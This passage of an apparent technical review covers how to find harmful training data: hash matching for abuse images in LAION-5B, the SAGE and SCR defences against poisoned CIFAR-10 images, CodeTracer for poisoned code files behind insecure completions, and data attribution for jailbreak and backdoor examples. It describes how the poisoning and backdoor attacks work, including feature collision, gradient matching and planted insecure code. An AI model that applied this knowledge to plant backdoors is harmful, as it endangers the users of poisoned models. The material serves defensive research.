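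LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in August 2024. LAION already had fingerprints of the original images, computed in 2023 to stop attackers from swapping the pictures behind the links. LAION (2024) compared these fingerprints with hash lists from the Canadian centre, Britain's Internet Watch Foundation and Thiel, and removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008.

The 1,008 validated links from the Stanford search equal 45% of the 2,236 links that LAION later matched, but the counts differ in too many ways for this to measure the search's recall. The 1,008 links still worked in December 2023, whereas many of the 2,236 were probably dead. The lists also came from different dates, and LAION removed matches without anyone checking the images. The second count also depends heavily on the first search, since 1,714 of the 2,236 links matched Thiel's own hashes.

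The other two lists allow a somewhat fairer comparison. The Canadian list matched 1,129 links and the British list matched 18. Of the 2,236 links, 522 were missing from Thiel's list, so his hashes covered 607 to 625 of the links on the other two lists.

| Counted as found by Stanford | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,008 validated links | 2,236 links removed | 45% |
| 1,714 links matching Thiel's hashes | 2,236 links removed | 77% |
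| 607 to 625 links matching Thiel's hashes | 1,129 to 1,147 links on the other two lists | about 54% |

Even the last figure is only a rough guide to recall. It may be too high, because the Canadian centre verified Thiel's finds and could have added them to its own list, or too low, because Thiel could not test dead links with PhotoDNA. Estimating the total number of abuse images requires two independent searches, so these overlapping searches are a poor basis for it.

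### "Known" is not "all"

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links leading to abuse images that its partners knew of in July 2024, and says the count refutes claims of many thousands. Some of the matched links were dead, so fewer than 2,236 still led to an image. But the count excludes any abuse images that the matching missed.

Some of those would have been known images in altered form. LAION used cryptographic hashes, which change completely if a single pixel does, so a resized copy of a listed image would not match. Thiel supplied 3,114 hashes, and at least 1,400 of them matched nothing. If those hashes came from images behind LAION-5B links, the files may have changed after LAION hashed them. The links would then remain in the cleaned dataset unless another filter removed them.

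Images that are on no list are a larger source of uncertainty. Thiel estimated that the true total was probably 30% to 50% more than he could analyse, to allow for dead links. His "gut feeling" was two to five times what he found, but he had no sample from which to calculate that.

It would have been feasible to measure recall for the known images with a random sample. By the rule of Lewis and colleagues, 14 hidden positives are enough to certify 80% recall with 95% confidence. At one known image in 2.6 million links, finding 14 would take about 36 million random checks, not many more than the Stanford search covered. PhotoDNA could run these checks in about 12 weeks, or longer allowing for dead links. But the checks would still rely on a hash list, so they could certify recall only for images already on the list.

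The searches also missed other kinds of bad example. During the cleaning, Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, separately reported 399 links to pictures that showed no abuse but might reveal private information about children. LAION confirmed only some of them and removed every link that matched the reports. Such pictures may be ordinary family photographs with low safety scores, no entry on a hash list and no particular similarity to the seed, so more searching from the 27 matches would probably not have found them. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes another case, in which someone found their own leaked medical records in LAION-5B.

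### What to remove, and how to publish it

LAION also removed about 65 million links, or 1.1% of the dataset, because they had a safety score above 0.95 and their text contained suspicious keywords. That is roughly 29,000 links for every one that matched a hash. LAION justified the threshold by saying that no match had scored lower, but in its own log it mentions 92 images from Thiel that had.

In most cleaning tasks, needless removals only waste data, but here they made the abuse images harder to find. Copies of the old dataset were still in circulation, and anyone could compare them with the new one. If LAION had deleted only the matches, the difference between the two versions would have been a list of links to abuse images. The extra removals hid those links among millions of others, and the dataset was so large that losing them mattered little.

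Later audits have used the same approach. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection examined NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train nudity detectors. *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset used for developing* reports nearly 680 images that the centre knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful images of minors. That is about one in a thousand, a far higher rate than in LAION-5B. The centre's staff could look at the images as well as match them, but they did not search for material new to the centre.

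Amazon scanned its training data on a much larger scale. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), the company made hundreds of thousands of reports in 2025 to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes such reports to the police. All came from hash matches. Amazon removed the material before training. It said it had deliberately set a loose threshold, which produced "a high percentage of false positives", but did not give the percentage.

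A false match deprives Amazon of one training image but is a much larger burden on the national center. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* counts 380,000 reports from Amazon in the first half of 2025 alone. The center told Pfefferkorn that these reports included neither the file nor its hash, so staff could not check the matches or trace the images. A center official called the reports "inactionable". A threshold that is sensible for deleting training images may therefore be far too loose for reporting crimes.

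Thiel came to think that removing known links would not be enough and suggested dropping whole categories, such as explicit images or images of children. This avoids depending on a hash list, but the searcher has to find every image in a far larger class. Cretu and seven co-authors (2025) showed that current detectors cannot remove all children from a dataset. They tried to make models generate children wearing glasses, as a harmless stand-in for abuse images. Even when only a small percentage of the images of children remained in the training data, some prompting methods succeeded with only a few more attempts than on a model trained on the unfiltered data.

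## Poisoned images found from two verified examples

Thiel could check candidates against lists of known abuse images, but nobody has a list of images an attacker has poisoned. SAGE, the method Han and colleagues tested, starts from 22 training images that an expert has verified, two poisoned and 20 clean. It then deletes any remaining training image that resembles the poisoned ones too closely.

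### Dogs that a network mistakes for a frog

Most of the tests use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. The attacker picks a photograph that the model will see after training, such as a photograph of a frog, and wants the model to call it a dog. The attacker alters 500 of the 5,000 dogs in the training set, changing each pixel value by at most 8, 16 or 22 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The altered images still look like dogs and keep the label "dog". The trained model gets that one frog wrong and otherwise behaves normally. This attack is not a backdoor, because there is no trigger.

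Han and colleagues tried three such attacks. Feature collision alters the dog images until a neural network's representations of them almost match its representation of the frog image, so a model that learns to classify them as dogs tends to classify the frog as a dog too. Bullseye polytope surrounds the frog image's representation with those of the poisoned dog images. Gradient matching alters the dog images so that training on them changes the model in the same direction as training on the frog image with the label "dog" would.

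In all three attacks, the poisoned images have the same target, so they probably share something that a network can detect but a person cannot.

### A vote among 22 images

A classifier trained on only 22 images would memorise them. SAGE therefore learns its embedding from a separate collection, CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes and no poison. At each training step, the network sees 200 images with their labels and has to predict the labels of 600 more from their similarity to the first 200. This teaches it to place images of the same class close together. The network then stays fixed, and the 22 verified images vote on each remaining training image:

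score = Σ gⱼ exp(τ × simⱼ) / Σ exp(τ × simⱼ)

Here simⱼ is the cosine similarity between the candidate and verified image j, and gⱼ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The number τ controls how much more the closest images count than the others. SAGE deletes the candidate if the score is at least 0.5.

The next table shows two votes with invented similarities and τ = 13. One candidate is a poisoned dog image and the other is an ordinary dog image.

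| Verified images | Similarity to poisoned dog | Weight | Similarity to ordinary dog | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned dog 1 | 0.7 | 8,955 | 0.5 | 665 |
| Poisoned dog 2 | 0.6 | 2,441 | 0.5 | 665 |
| Clean dog 1 | 0.6 | 2,441 | 0.7 | 8,955 |
| Clean dog 2 | 0.5 | 665 | 0.6 | 2,441 |
| 18 clean images of other classes | 0.2 each | 242 in total | 0.2 each | 242 in total |
| **Score** | | **0.77** | | **0.10** |

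SAGE would delete the first dog and keep the second. The result depends heavily on τ, which the network learns during training. Han and colleagues report τ as about 13 in one table and 3.5 in another, apparently for the same set-up. At τ = 3.5, the 18 unrelated images would count for much more, and the poisoned dog would score only 0.28.

### What the vote found

On CIFAR-10, SAGE found an average of 480 to 500 of the 500 poisoned images, depending on the attack and its strength. It deleted 769 to 995 images in total, of which 35% to 51% were clean. Without a defence, the bullseye polytope attack succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials and gradient matching in 75% to 100%. After the deletions, bullseye polytope never succeeded and gradient matching succeeded in 5% of trials or fewer.

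The next table compares SAGE with three methods that start without verified examples. Deep k-NN deletes an image if its label differs from the most common label among its neighbours. EPIC, from *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), deletes images that affect the model differently from other images during training. Meta-Sift, from *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), looks for a split of the data in which a model trained on one part does badly on the other. The attacks in this table are of medium strength (16 steps).

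| Method | Bullseye polytope: poisons found / images deleted | Attack success | Gradient matching: poisons found / images deleted | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 100% | – | 95% |
| SAGE | 496 / 832 | 0% | 480 / 897 | 5% |
| Deep k-NN | 176 / 363 | 0% | 39 / 225 | 10% |
| EPIC | 481 / 9,237 | 15% | 60 / 20,174 | 5% |
| Meta-Sift | 84 / 1,000 | 35% | 51 / 1,000 | 40% |

The comparison is unfair to Meta-Sift, which is designed to select a small clean set. Han and colleagues instead used it to delete the 1,000 images it ranked as least clean.

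An attack's success rate is a poor measure of recall. Deep k-NN found only 39 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons, yet the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 10%. A few of the poisons may cause most of the attack's effect. The retraining may also have weakened the attack by itself, since the model's accuracy on ordinary images fell from 95% to 90% after Deep k-NN deleted only 225 of the 50,000 images. SAGE's models lost about as much accuracy against this attack, so SAGE's deletions may not have caused that loss.

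SAGE did less well on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes. It found 126 of 250 poisons and deleted 61 clean images. Attack success fell from 30% to 10%, which Han and colleagues take as a sign that the attack needs most of its poisons to work. But with 20 trials, successes fell only from six to two, which could be chance. In the same test, attack success rose to 50% after Meta-Sift removed about three poisons.

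SAGE's precision would be much lower if the poison were rarer. In CIFAR-10, 1 in 100 images was poisoned, and SAGE wrongly deleted between 0.5% and 1% of the clean ones. If 1 in 10,000 images were poisoned and the error rates stayed the same, only 1% to 2% of the deleted images would be poisoned.

### Why the clean examples matter

The 20 clean images include two from each class. When Han and colleagues chose them at random instead, SAGE deleted about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with about 180 to 220 for a balanced set. (Their main results give a higher figure for balanced sets, roughly 350 to 500 for the same three attacks.) With randomly chosen clean images, SAGE also needed about five verified poisons, rather than two, to find most of the others.

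This follows from how the vote works. If two more images from other classes replace the clean dogs in the verified set, the ordinary dog in the example is closest to the two poisoned dogs, simply because they are dogs, and its score rises from 0.10 to 0.83. A random sample of 20 images from ten equally sized classes misses at least one class nearly four times in five.

The number of clean images therefore has to grow with the number of classes. Tiny ImageNet would need 400, two from each class. Their combined weight would also make poisons harder to catch. With 398 unrelated clean images instead of 18, the poisoned dog's score would fall from 0.77 to 0.57. A web-scale corpus has no fixed list of classes, so the searcher would have to guess which kinds of harmless examples could be mistaken for the poison.

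### Backdoors, with and without a seed

Han and colleagues also tested four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, again with 500 correctly labelled poisoned images. The figures below are the share of images from other classes that the retrained model assigned to the attacker's target class when the trigger was present.

| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | Confusion training | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
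| Narcissus | 91% | 13% | 4% | 10% | 5% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 27% | 89% | 81% | 7% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 46% | 94% | 57% | 10% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 34% | 94% | 76% | 7% |

SAGE weakened every attack but left all four usable. The other three methods don't start from known poisons. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) divides each class into two groups by the network's internal activity, because a poisoned model puts poisoned and genuine images in the same class for different reasons. In the version tested here, the smaller group is suspect. Confusion training, from *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022), adds clean images with random labels so that the model fails to learn the ordinary classes but still learns the trigger. Images whose given labels it still predicts are suspect. FLARE looks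 for unusual activity in all layers of the network. It stopped the attacks best, but models trained on the images it kept were right only 46% to 55% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% for SAGE.

*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a newer method, suggests that finding backdoored images may not require a poisoned seed. It uses 30 verified clean images per class instead. For each training image, SCR blends the clean images of the same class to match the image's embedding as closely as possible, then subtracts the blend. The remainder varies among ordinary images, but the trigger leaves a similar remainder in every poisoned image, so SCR looks for a class in which many remainders point the same way. Across 12 backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, it found 99.7% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones.

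The two methods have not been compared directly. SCR was tested on 12 attacks, which did not include the four in the table, and it used 300 verified images for CIFAR-10, while SAGE used 22. SCR also assumes that all the poisons target one class and share a trigger. SAGE did best on the attacks on the single frog, which have no such trigger. Two known poisons are therefore probably most useful when there is no trigger.

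### Where would two verified poisons come from?

People are unlikely to find poisoned images by looking. In a study by Zeng and colleagues, 48 annotators each reviewed 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 of them poisoned. They missed over 86% of the poisons with correct labels, while someone who flagged 100 images at random would miss 90%. They caught about nine in ten poisons when the attacker had also changed the labels. Annotators also flagged 9% of clean images. If that rate held for the attacks that left labels correct, about six in seven of the images they called poisoned were clean. The images were only 32 pixels wide, and sharper ones might be easier to judge.

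A slower forensic examination might do better, but the expert would have to examine about 200 images to find two poisons if 1% of the images were poisoned, and about 20,000 if 0.01% were. Records of where the data came from could narrow the search. An attacker can replace a dataset's images by buying expired domains that the dataset links to, and fingerprints like LAION's would show which files had changed. The model's behaviour would be less useful, because somebody would have to notice the one frog it gets wrong.

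Software can also produce a provisional seed. Models often learn a backdoor sooner than they learn ordinary images, so *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2023) treats the 1% of images with the lowest training error as poisoned and uses them to find the rest. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) starts with the half of the images that have the lowest error and repeatedly retrains a model to learn the backdoor and forget everything else. On CIFAR-10, its larger model found 99.7% of the poisons with 66% precision, but the attacker had usually poisoned 10% of the images, ten times as many as in the SAGE tests. Selecting images by training error can also do worse than selecting them at random. When Zeng and colleagues tried it against the Narcissus attack, only 82% of the images with the highest early training error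 were clean, compared with 90% expected from a random choice.

The 20 clean images are easier to obtain. Meta-Sift selected 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 from each class, and included no poisons in any of 12 attacks. Checking by eye is riskier. One dog image in ten is poisoned in the SAGE tests, so if an annotator missed 86% of poisons, a pair of "clean" dogs would include at least one poison nearly a fifth of the time. If clean dog 1 in the example were a poison with a similarity of 0.7 to the poisoned dog being scored, that dog's score would fall from 0.77 to 0.54. Han and colleagues did not test the effect of errors in the verified set, but Zeng and colleagues found that one poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean images cut another detector's recall from nearly 100% to 3%.

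The verified poisons in the SAGE tests also came from the same 500 images as the hidden ones, all made by one attack for one target. A real dataset might contain poisons from several attacks, with verified examples from only one. Han and colleagues did not test attackers who deliberately make their poisons differ from one another, although they consider this the most serious threat to the method. They also did not test SAGE on text, which would require a new embedding.

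## Poisoned code files traced from one malicious completion

SAGE needs two verified poisons, which are hard to find by looking through training data. It may be easier to start from a bad output of the trained model. A code-completion model suggests the next lines as a programmer types, and a backdoored one suggests insecure code when the trigger appears. If a programmer notices and reports the suggestion, the company that trained the model can use it as a seed to search for the training files that caused it.

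### Discarding the innocent examples

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) introduced this kind of search for models that classify images and malware. The method starts from one input that the model got wrong, such as a stop sign with a yellow sticker that it classified as a speed-limit sign. It splits the training examples into two clusters by their estimated effect on the model's parameters, removes one cluster's influence from the model, and tests the same input again. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the method rules out that cluster as a cause of the error. It then splits the remaining examples and repeats the process until it can rule out no more.

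Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8%. The missed examples seem to have contributed little to the attacks. In one attack, removing them lowered the success rate by 0.08%, versus 1.02% for the same number of randomly chosen poisoned examples. But poisoned examples were plentiful, making up 10% of the training data in the standard tests where the attacker changed labels.

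### From a bad suggestion to 500 files

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a method for finding poisoned code files. It needs the reported prompt and completion and the fine-tuning files, but no record of how each file changed the model. This is possible because a backdoored model largely repeats the insecure code in the poisoned files, so the report contains a rough copy of that code, whereas an image classifier's wrong label gives no such clue.

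CodeTracer has three stages:

1. A language model reads the report and writes a "fingerprint" of the unsafe behaviour. The fingerprint names the flaw, explains why it is dangerous, lists other ways to write the same code and quotes the unsafe lines.
2. A neural network trained on code computes an embedding of the quoted lines and of every function in every training file. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files with the highest scores.
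3. The language model compares each of the 500 files with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour. CodeTracer flags the file as poisoned if the answer is yes.

A file's score in the second stage depends only on its most similar function:

score = max sim(quoted lines, function i), over all functions i in the file

Here sim is cosine similarity. Suppose a poisoned file has one function with a similarity of 0.9 and nine harmless ones with 0.2, while every function in a clean file has 0.4. The poisoned file's average is 0.27, so ranking by average would put the clean file first. Ranking by maximum puts the poisoned file first, and an attacker cannot hide a poisoned function by adding harmless ones to the file.

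### How many poisoned files did it find?

Gao and colleagues mixed poisoned files into 80,000 clean Python files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They tested eight attacks, seven with 20 poisoned files and one, TrojanPuzzle, with 140. Each attack taught the model one of three insecure habits:

- filling in web page templates without neutralising what users typed, which can let an attacker run scripts in visitors' browsers
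- connecting to other servers without checking their identity certificates
- setting up a server that accepts connections from every network

CodeTracer missed an average of 3% or less of the poisoned files in each of the 24 settings. Removing the files it flagged cut the attacks' success rate from between 17% and 89% of test prompts to 3% or less. Tracing one report took 47 seconds and cost $0.33, or less than a tenth of a cent for each file judged. Adding irrelevant code to the reports left the miss rate at 3% or below.

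On the same task, Poison Forensics missed 17% to 89% of the poisoned files. Gao and colleagues explain that attackers design these files to look harmless, so the files do not form a cluster of their own. Two simpler clustering methods missed 55% to 91% in the tests with unsafe templates. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) also reports that clustering methods have significant limitations when poisoned code has no trigger.

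Rarity may matter as much as disguise. The 20 poisoned files made up 0.025% of the 80,020 files, a share 400 times smaller than the 10% in Shan and colleagues' standard tests. A method that repeatedly splits the data in two can easily isolate a tenth of it, but 20 files will hardly affect where the split falls. The comparison does not show how much of the failure comes from disguise and how much from rarity.

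### Two flags in three are wrong

Gao and colleagues report CodeTracer's false-positive rate as 0.00, but this figure is rounded. In one of the template tests, CodeTracer flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, a rate of 0.05%. It also flagged about 20 poisoned files, so about two-thirds of its flags were wrong. Its overall accuracy in that test was still 99.95%, though a tool that flagged nothing would have scored 99.975%.

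The next table gives the precision for the seven attacks with 20 poisoned files, calculated from the published counts. The last column estimates how many of the 80,000 clean files also contain the insecure code. These estimates are scaled down from counts in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024), which searched 432,243 similar GitHub files for the same three patterns and found 10, 471 and 24 matches.

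| Insecure code | Clean files flagged | Precision | Clean files likely to contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe templates | 26 to 51 | 28% to 43% | 2 |
| No certificate check | 25 to 72 | 22% to 44% | 87 |
| Server open to every network | 32 to 69 | 22% to 38% | 4 |

For certificate checks, many of the "false" positives may be files where an honest programmer wrote the same insecure line. The other two patterns are too rare for exact matches to explain most of the flagged files. Some of those files may contain the flaw in a form that a text search misses, and others were probably flagged by mistake. With TrojanPuzzle, precision was 72% to 83%, mainly because there were seven times as many poisoned files to find.

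How much these errors matter depends on what the company does with the flagged files. Removing 40 files out of 80,000 does a model little harm, and may even help if those files contain insecure code. But a company that banned everyone whose files CodeTracer flagged would punish about two innocent people for each attacker's file. Shan and colleagues wanted very high precision because a false positive could lead to a false accusation.

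### Retrieval sets a ceiling on recall

The language model can only flag files that the embedding search retrieves. As in legal review, the recall of the separate stages multiplies, so if the search retrieves 18 of 20 poisoned files, overall recall cannot exceed 90%, however good the language model is. Gao and colleagues tried different retrieval limits on the template flaw:

| Files retrieved | Poisoned files missed |
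|---|---|
| 250 | 5% to 9% |
| 500 | 0% to 3% |
| 1,000 | 0% to 2% |
| 2,000 | 1% to 4% |
| 5,000 | 1% to 4% |

Raising the limit from 250 to 500 recovered another 4% to 8% of the poisoned files, depending on the attack. Beyond 1,000, the miss rate rose slightly, likely because the language model does not always give the same answer about the same file. Retrieval cannot be the cause, since a longer list includes everything on the shorter one.

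The corpus is small enough that the company could skip retrieval and judge all 80,020 files, which would cost about $53 at the same price per file. This would remove the limit that retrieval puts on recall but would probably add false positives. Judging 8 million files would cost about $5,300 per report.

Gao and colleagues also tested CodeTracer on the template flaw with 8,000,000 clean files and the same number of poisoned files as in the smaller tests. It missed at most 2% of the poisoned files, which is better than the smaller tests would suggest. In those tests, about one poisoned file in 20 ranked between 251st and 500th, behind more than 200 clean files. With 100 times as many clean files of the same kind, more than 20,000 should rank ahead of such a file, putting it far beyond a limit of 500. The limit may have been higher in the large test, or the extra clean files may have been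 less like the poisoned ones.

The template flaw is also the easiest of the three to search for at that scale, because honest programmers rarely write it. At the rate in the earlier count, 8 million files would include about 190 with the unsafe template code but 8,700 that skip the certificate check. A search for the certificate flaw would have to fit the 20 poisoned files into 500 places when thousands of unpoisoned files have the same flaw.

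CodeTracer can also miss poisoned files when there are more of them than its limit of 500. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the attacks, using up to 2,240 poisoned files for TrojanPuzzle, and report that CodeTracer stayed accurate. With that limit, though, its recall on 2,240 files could not have been higher than 22%. Either they raised the limit for these tests, or "accurate" refers to overall accuracy, which would still be about 98% with 1,740 poisoned files missed.

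If the language model still flags many files near the bottom of the list, more poisoned files probably rank below it, and the searcher should keep reading, as in legal review. CodeTracer makes only one pass and does not use the files it finds to improve the ranking.

Reading further down one list of search results may not be enough to find the remaining poisoned files. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that the number of values in an embedding limits how many different sets of top results a search can return, so for some groups of documents, no single query puts the whole group at the top. Weller and colleagues also built a collection with very simple queries on which even the best embedding models failed.

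Using several queries can find matches that a single query misses, as Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025) showed in *Eradicating the Unseen*. They searched all of GitHub for projects containing one insecure piece of code for serving files over the web. GitHub's code search returns at most 1,000 results, so whenever a query reached that limit, their program added another word from the files it had already found. Each narrower query returned a different part of the full set. The program then ran the candidate projects and attacked them, confirming the flaw in 1,756. CodeTracer could divide its search similarly, for example by using each rewritten form in the fingerprint as a separate query.

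### Several campaigns at once

A corpus may contain poison from more than one attacker. Gao and colleagues tested combinations of two or three attacks that jointly caused the bad completion, and CodeTracer missed only 1% to 2% of the poisoned files. All these attacks taught the model to write the same unsafe template code, so one fingerprint could describe them all.

In another test, the corpus contained four attacks, but only one had caused the reported completion. CodeTracer missed 1% to 2% of that attack's files. The published figures do not establish Gao and colleagues' conclusion that it identifies the true source. If CodeTracer had also flagged all 60 files from the other three attacks, its false-positive rate would have risen by only about 0.07 percentage points and could still have rounded to 0.00. It probably did flag many of them, because the language model is instructed to look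 for the same unsafe behaviour and ignore differences in wording.

Flagging all four attacks helps clean the corpus, although it is a mistake if the aim is to find out who caused an incident. It does not help with other kinds of unsafe behaviour, because a report about templates produces a fingerprint specific to templates. Files that teach the model to skip certificate checks would stay in the corpus until somebody reported that behaviour too.

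### A reviewer that knows what to look for

CodeTracer's results depend heavily on telling the language model what to look for. In the template tests, a language-model detector that wasn't given a reported completion missed 62% to 89% of the poisoned files. CodeTracer missed 31% to 51% without the fingerprint. Replacing the language model's final judgement with a clustering of similarity scores raised the miss rate to 40% to 85%.

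Newer models also miss many flaws when nobody tells them what to look for. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, gave eight leading models 265 real code changes, nearly all of which had introduced a security flaw. Individual models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws, and all eight missed 23. In 68% of the misses, the model had raised a concern about a file that contained the flaw but had misunderstood what was wrong. Such a warning would still help someone cleaning a corpus, because the right file would get a second look. These flaws were accidental, so the figures may not apply to code that an attacker has disguised.

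A reviewer can also examine the trained model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had a language model judge whether a customer's fine-tuning job was malicious. The eight attacks used examples that would each pass a content filter. The auditor caught 23.1% of the malicious jobs at a false-positive rate of 1% when it could only view the training data. It caught 56.2% when it could also question the model before and after fine-tuning, run code, read summaries of the data and test the model for harmful answers. The auditor judges the whole job and does not identify which examples to remove, but a positive verdict could prompt a search for a bad output to use as a seed.

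A reviewer who judges files one at a time may also underestimate what the whole collection will teach a model. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples can fail to create a backdoor by itself but create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. CodeTracer partly avoids this problem because its search begins only after the model has misbehaved. In one test, Gao and colleagues split the unsafe template code into pieces that were harmless separately, and CodeTracer still missed only 2% of the files.

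### When the report is false

CodeTracer assumes that every report is honest and that a backdoor caused the bad completion. Either assumption can be wrong. Akhoundali and colleagues traced the insecure code they studied back to about 2010 and found that it had spread through tutorials and programming forums. No attacker planted it, but popular chatbots now reproduce it, even when asked for secure code. Given a report about such code, CodeTracer would find files by honest programmers who had copied a bad example and label those files as poisoned.

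Someone could also invent a report to get a rival's files deleted or the rival blamed for an attack. The fingerprint would then describe whatever code the false report contained. If that code was common and harmless, the language model might wrongly find the same behaviour in hundreds of harmless files. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the risk and suggest that a person briefly check each report. Shan and colleagues also want human confirmation of the result, and reliable records of where the data came from, before anyone is blamed.

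Checking by hand may be impractical if there are many reports. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how curl, a widely used data-transfer program, permanently ended its payments for reports of security flaws after AI-written reports pushed the share that proved real below 5%. If reports of bad completions were equally unreliable, a company would trace at least 20 for each real one. Those 20 traces would cost only about $7 in computing, but someone would have to examine the files flagged by each.

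Using more language models to check the reports is not safe. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, some of them instructed to find objections, all agreed that a security flaw was real, but a single practical test disproved it.

The company can enter the reported prompt several times into both its fine-tuned model and the version from before fine-tuning, and see whether the insecure code appears. If both versions produce the code, the fine-tuning files are probably not the main cause. If only the fine-tuned version does, the company can retrain without the flagged files and try the prompt again. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, removing the right files nearly always stopped the attack, so a backdoor that survives retraining suggests that the search found the wrong files or too few of them. If the insecure code disappears, that is weaker evidence about any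 particular file, because the same thing would happen if only 20 of the 60 deleted files were poisoned.

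## Unsafe chat examples found by their effect on the model

CodeTracer can search from a description of the bad output because a poisoned code file contains roughly the code that the model later writes. This kind of search is harder for unsafe chat answers. A model that has learned to help with one crime may help with others that its training data never mention, so an unsafe answer may share no words with the conversations that led to it. Data attribution instead uses the model to estimate how much each training conversation contributed to the answer.

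The direct way to measure a training example's effect on the model is to retrain the model without that example and see what changes. Doing this for 41,000 examples would take 41,000 training runs, so most methods use approximations that need only one run. They represent each example as a long list of numbers taken from the model, then rank the training set by similarity to a few known unsafe examples.

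### From a training step to a similarity score

Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps. The gradient of an example lists how quickly the model's error on that example would rise as each parameter increased, and a training step moves the parameters the opposite way. Let g(z) be the gradient of a training example z, and g(q) the gradient of a known unsafe example q. One step of size η on z then changes the error on q by about

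change in error on q ≈ −η × g(q) · g(z)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the sum is positive, learning z also makes the model better at producing q. Some examples have much larger gradients than others, so many methods divide by the lengths of the two lists, which gives the cosine similarity:

score(z) = g(q) · g(z) / (|g(q)| × |g(z)|)

In a model with only two parameters, a seed example might have the gradient (3, 4). A training example with the gradient (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96, and one with (4, −3) scores zero. To a first approximation, the example that scores zero has no effect on the unsafe answer, even if it is about the same subject as the seed.

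The same formula works with activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes a text. Activations mainly reflect what the text is about, whereas gradients reflect what the model would learn from it. Activations take much less computation and storage, since a gradient has an entry for each of a language model's billions of parameters.

### Ordinary words drown out the unsafe ones

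Both kinds of list usually average over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer, and most tokens in an unsafe answer are harmless. Suppose the seed answer has 10 unsafe tokens and 90 ordinary words about cars. For simplicity, let all unsafe tokens point in one direction and the ordinary words of each subject in another, with all these directions at right angles to one another. The table compares the seed with an unsafe answer about cooking, in the same proportions, and a harmless answer about cars. In the last column, the 90 ordinary words in each unsafe answer count as only two tokens.

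| Compared with the seed | Similarity, all tokens averaged | Similarity, ordinary words reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answer about cooking | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Harmless answer about cars | 0.99 | 0.20 |

With plain averaging, the harmless answer ranks far above the unsafe one. Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, identify this as a main weakness of earlier methods. Their denoising step, which works with activations or gradients, reduces the contribution of neutral tokens in both the seed and the training examples before they are compared.

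One task is to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering a request it should refuse, along with the model's answers. The training set holds about 41,000 conversations, of which 97 are unsafe in one version and 65 in the other. The seed comes from a review of fewer than 200 candidates. Only about 0.2% of the conversations are unsafe, and even a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 400 safe ones.

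Measuring precision and recall in the top 100 avoids choosing a threshold. With 97 unsafe conversations, a perfect ranking would have 97% precision and 100% recall, but with 65, precision could not exceed 65%, so lower precision in that case doesn't necessarily mean a worse ranking. Someone who reviewed 200 candidates and then the top 100 would have read less than 1% of the conversations.

Pan and colleagues report that denoising improves attribution considerably and that the denoised method beats the best existing detectors, most of which are moderation classifiers. An earlier version of their method beat those detectors by up to 7.5% on jailbreaks, measured by average precision across recall levels. Their method also detects gender bias, which illustrates an advantage of starting from examples, since a seed can define a category that a moderation classifier wasn't built to recognise.

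The two approaches overlap, though, because for answers that mixed safe and unsafe content, the earlier version used moderation classifiers to pick the small unsafe target set. A kind of jailbreak that the classifiers cannot recognise would then be missing from that set, and the search would be no more likely to find it than the searches that began with a keyword filter.

### One backdoor found and another missed

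RepT, a method from *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), avoids the averaging problem by using only two positions in each conversation. It joins the activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarise the request, to a gradient at the first token of the answer, which indicates how the model must change to begin its answer. This gradient is taken with respect to the activations, so it is far shorter than a gradient over the parameters. The score is the cosine similarity between the joined lists.

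They tested the method on fine-tuning sets that mixed ordinary instructions with a small number of planted examples. In the backdoor test, 250 of 5,000 examples were poisoned, so the precision of the top 250 is also the recall. These are the results for Llama 2, one of three models they tried:

| Method | Harmful examples: precision in top 10 | In top 250 | Backdoor: precision in top 10 | In top 250 |
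|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0% | 10% | 5% | 6% |
| TracIn | 4% | 13% | 4% | 6% |
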